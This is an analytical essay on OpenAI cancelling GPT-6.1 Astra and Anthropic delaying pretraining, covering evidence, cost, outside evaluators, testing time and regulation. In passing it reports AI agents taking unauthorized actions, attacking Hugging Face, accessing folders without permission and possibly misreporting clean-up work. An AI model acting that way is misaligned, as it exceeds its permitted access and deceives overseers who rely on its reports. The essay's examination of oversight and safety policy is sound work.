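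This let its managers act on faults that no capability threshold covered. It also makes the decision hard to use as a precedent, because outsiders can't tell what result would stop the next model. The timing may have influenced the decision. OpenAI had paused training three days earlier because of its agents' conduct, and the UK AI Security Institute published its report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on the day of the cancellation. Without these events, the same test results might have led to a release with extra monitoring.

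OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra and moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. Outsiders therefore can't test the models side by side to measure how far OpenAI repaired the two faults. Tests of the new model alone would show only how often it misbehaves now, and they would have to cover both faults, since an agent could report a clean-up honestly but open a folder it had no permission to use.

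### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Some news reports conflated them. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week pause in a model's public release. But in the passage of the essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the six weeks apply to *pretraining*, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data.

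Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that the company wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment. He said Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, and that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. The company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

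Anthropic had also recently postponed the general release of some new models because the classifiers that block misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Separately, it had limited its own staff's use of one advanced model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The concern, Johnson explains, is that a stronger model without safeguards to match its abilities is more likely to help criminals or take unauthorised actions such as hacking.

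The fourth measure is a waiting period before companies use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. A model can write training code or generate data for its successor, so a hidden fault could spread before anyone notices it. Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try 14 days, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

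Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that build its models to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. These moves may matter more than the extra six weeks, which would achieve little without people assigned to use them.

During its earlier training pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old jobs. Such criteria are better than a date, since January could come before the security work is finished. Anthropic's promise to extend the delay serves a similar purpose, but it depends on whether Anthropic itself is satisfied, which is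 a much vaguer test.

### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

Amodei had first called for a slower pace in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that spending more on preventing risks was no longer enough, and that companies also had to improve their models' abilities more slowly so that prevention could keep up. Ball (2026) explains in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors across the industry and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

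He still thought the campaigners who called for a pause in 2023 were too early. The models of that time could not act as coherent agents or deceive people, he argued, so studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. This is a reasonable point about when to delay, because testers learn most from a model that can already misbehave in the ways that worry them. For the same reason, Anthropic can learn only so much from postponing pretraining. Until January its researchers can study only the models they already have, and the next one may fail differently.

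In the November essay, Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise.

He also defends staying at the front of the field. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a leading company adopts a safety practice, and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up everyone else.

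There is some evidence for this effect. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed the industry had to slow down and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's pilot began two months later. The evidence is weaker for delays, since OpenAI had announced a training pause before Anthropic disclosed its own.

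### Evidence, cost and outside checks

| | OpenAI's cancellation | Anthropic's pretraining delay |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence behind it | Bad behaviour in tests of a finished model | No incident, but a higher internal standard |
| What the company gave up | A launch planned for October | At least six weeks of work on the next generation |
| What customers could still use | GPT-6 Astra and its smaller relatives | All current Claude models |
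| What outsiders could check | Very little, since they could not use the model | Possibly the training schedule, through embedded evaluators |

OpenAI had stronger evidence for its decision, because it had observed the faults it wanted to keep from reaching the public. Anthropic acted earlier, on the general expectation that a more capable model would need better protection. That is how a precaution should work, but it makes the decision harder to judge, because nobody can weigh the delay against a danger that Anthropic has not described.

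Neither company withdrew an existing product. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month. Anthropic's delay affects only an unreleased generation of models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

The more important effect of a delay is that it weakens a company's position against its rivals. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up almost half its lead. He puts Chinese developers 6 to 12 months behind at most, so the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over them.

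Outsiders could check little of this. A cancelled model leaves no public record of what it would have done, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI prevented serious harm or was too cautious. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are embedded at Anthropic and could in principle confirm that pretraining had not begun and that staff had moved. The public would still learn only what the evaluators were free to report. In September, Amodei wrote of Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

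### What the extra time can buy

Delaying a release helps against an unknown risk mainly by giving people time to run more tests, build safeguards and investigate odd results before the risk reaches the public. How much the extra testing helps depends on how rare a failure is and whether the tests can trigger it.

Suppose a new file agent makes a locked folder public once in 100,000 clean-ups, and the provider can test 2,000 realistic clean-ups a day. The table gives the chance of seeing the failure at least once during waits of different lengths.

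| Length of wait | Clean-ups tested | Chance of seeing the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 28,000 | 24% |
| 6 weeks | 84,000 | 57% |
| 60 days | 120,000 | 70% |
| 90 days | 180,000 | 83% |

On these numbers, a provider would probably miss the failure in the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying, but find it in the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the industry. But if none of the practice folders is locked, the chance of finding it is zero however long the wait. More time doesn't correct a poor choice of tests, although a provider could use some of it for open-ended red teaming or to invite testers with different ideas.

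The timing of a delay also affects what a company can do with it. OpenAI stopped after training, so its staff could examine the model that worried them, but the weights already existed and could have been stolen or misused. Anthropic stopped before pretraining, when there were no weights to steal. It can use the weeks to improve its security and monitoring, which protect against many dangers that nobody has identified, but it will still have to test the new model once it exists. A company that is unsure about both its security and its model's behaviour needs a delay before pretraining and another after training.

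Improving safeguards is a more predictable use of a delay than searching for unknown faults. Anthropic knew that its misuse classifiers were below standard, so it could improve them, measure the result, and end the delay when the work was done. A search for unimagined failures has no clear end point.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered OpenAI's summer pause a positive sign. According to Axios, she argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than delay for a fixed period. This approach avoids arbitrary dates but requires a standard that somebody can check. OpenAI did not publish one with its cancellation, nor did Anthropic with its postponement.

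### Commercial motives and competition

Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the announcement was "safety-washing". Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of their training anyway. In that case it would give up almost nothing by delaying. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose a deception as blatant as using the pause as cover for racing ahead. That is plausible, but a whistleblower would have less to expose if the delay were real but required little sacrifice. Evaluators could help settle the question by comparing Anthropic's current plans for its computers with those it had before November.

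Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose about 7% after Amodei's announcement. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss, which makes it harder to present as a great sacrifice. But the delay may not explain the rise, because Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Even if the delay did raise the share price, it could still have been good for safety.

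In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf had raised a broader objection to Amodei's first essay. He accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom and credits Amodei with admitting it. But he points out that Amodei's company was winning the race, and he doubts that the industry can restrain itself. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale. He also rejects a comparison between METR's monitoring and banking supervision, because bank regulators can impose serious penalties.

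Amodei responds to such doubts by saying that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees only in part, writing that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He mainly disagrees with the standard itself. He considers even the safety level that Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate", so encouraging rivals to match it would not justify speeding up the field. If he is right, a six-week delay could meet all of Anthropic's goals and still be far too short.

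Anthropic's policy shows how competition weakens voluntary restraint. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic loosened its unilateral commitments in February 2026 because competitors might not follow. Nine months later, it slowed down without waiting for an agreement, but only by weeks.

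Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic could delay its model because American companies had made it harder for Chinese developers to copy their models, and because safety problems had already delayed OpenAI by a similar amount of time. If so, Anthropic lost little time relative to OpenAI, its closest rival, and might not repeat the delay if OpenAI were not also held up.

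Dearnaley also defends Anthropic's refusal to stop while others continue. He argues that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only a 60% chance when a less careful company does, Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by dropping out. The reasoning holds if the numbers are right, but he chose them for illustration, and every developer that considers itself the most careful can use the same argument to justify continuing. The argument is also much weaker against a delay that leaves a company near the front than against a full stop.

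Amodei agrees that voluntary action is not enough, which narrows his dispute with Karpf. His November essay calls for laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. He also wants the government to slow the industry, either by limiting the computing power companies spend on AI research or by blocking the training or release of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. He prefers blocking, because a company could then move faster by making its models safer. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to carry out the mandatory tests.

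A law would make waiting less of a competitive disadvantage, at least among the companies it covers. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 90 days and immediately uses each model to help develop the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 16%, but a wait of 60 to 90 days could lengthen it by 67% to 100%. Few companies would accept the longer wait if their rivals could carry on without one, and Anthropic has so far volunteered only for the shorter one.
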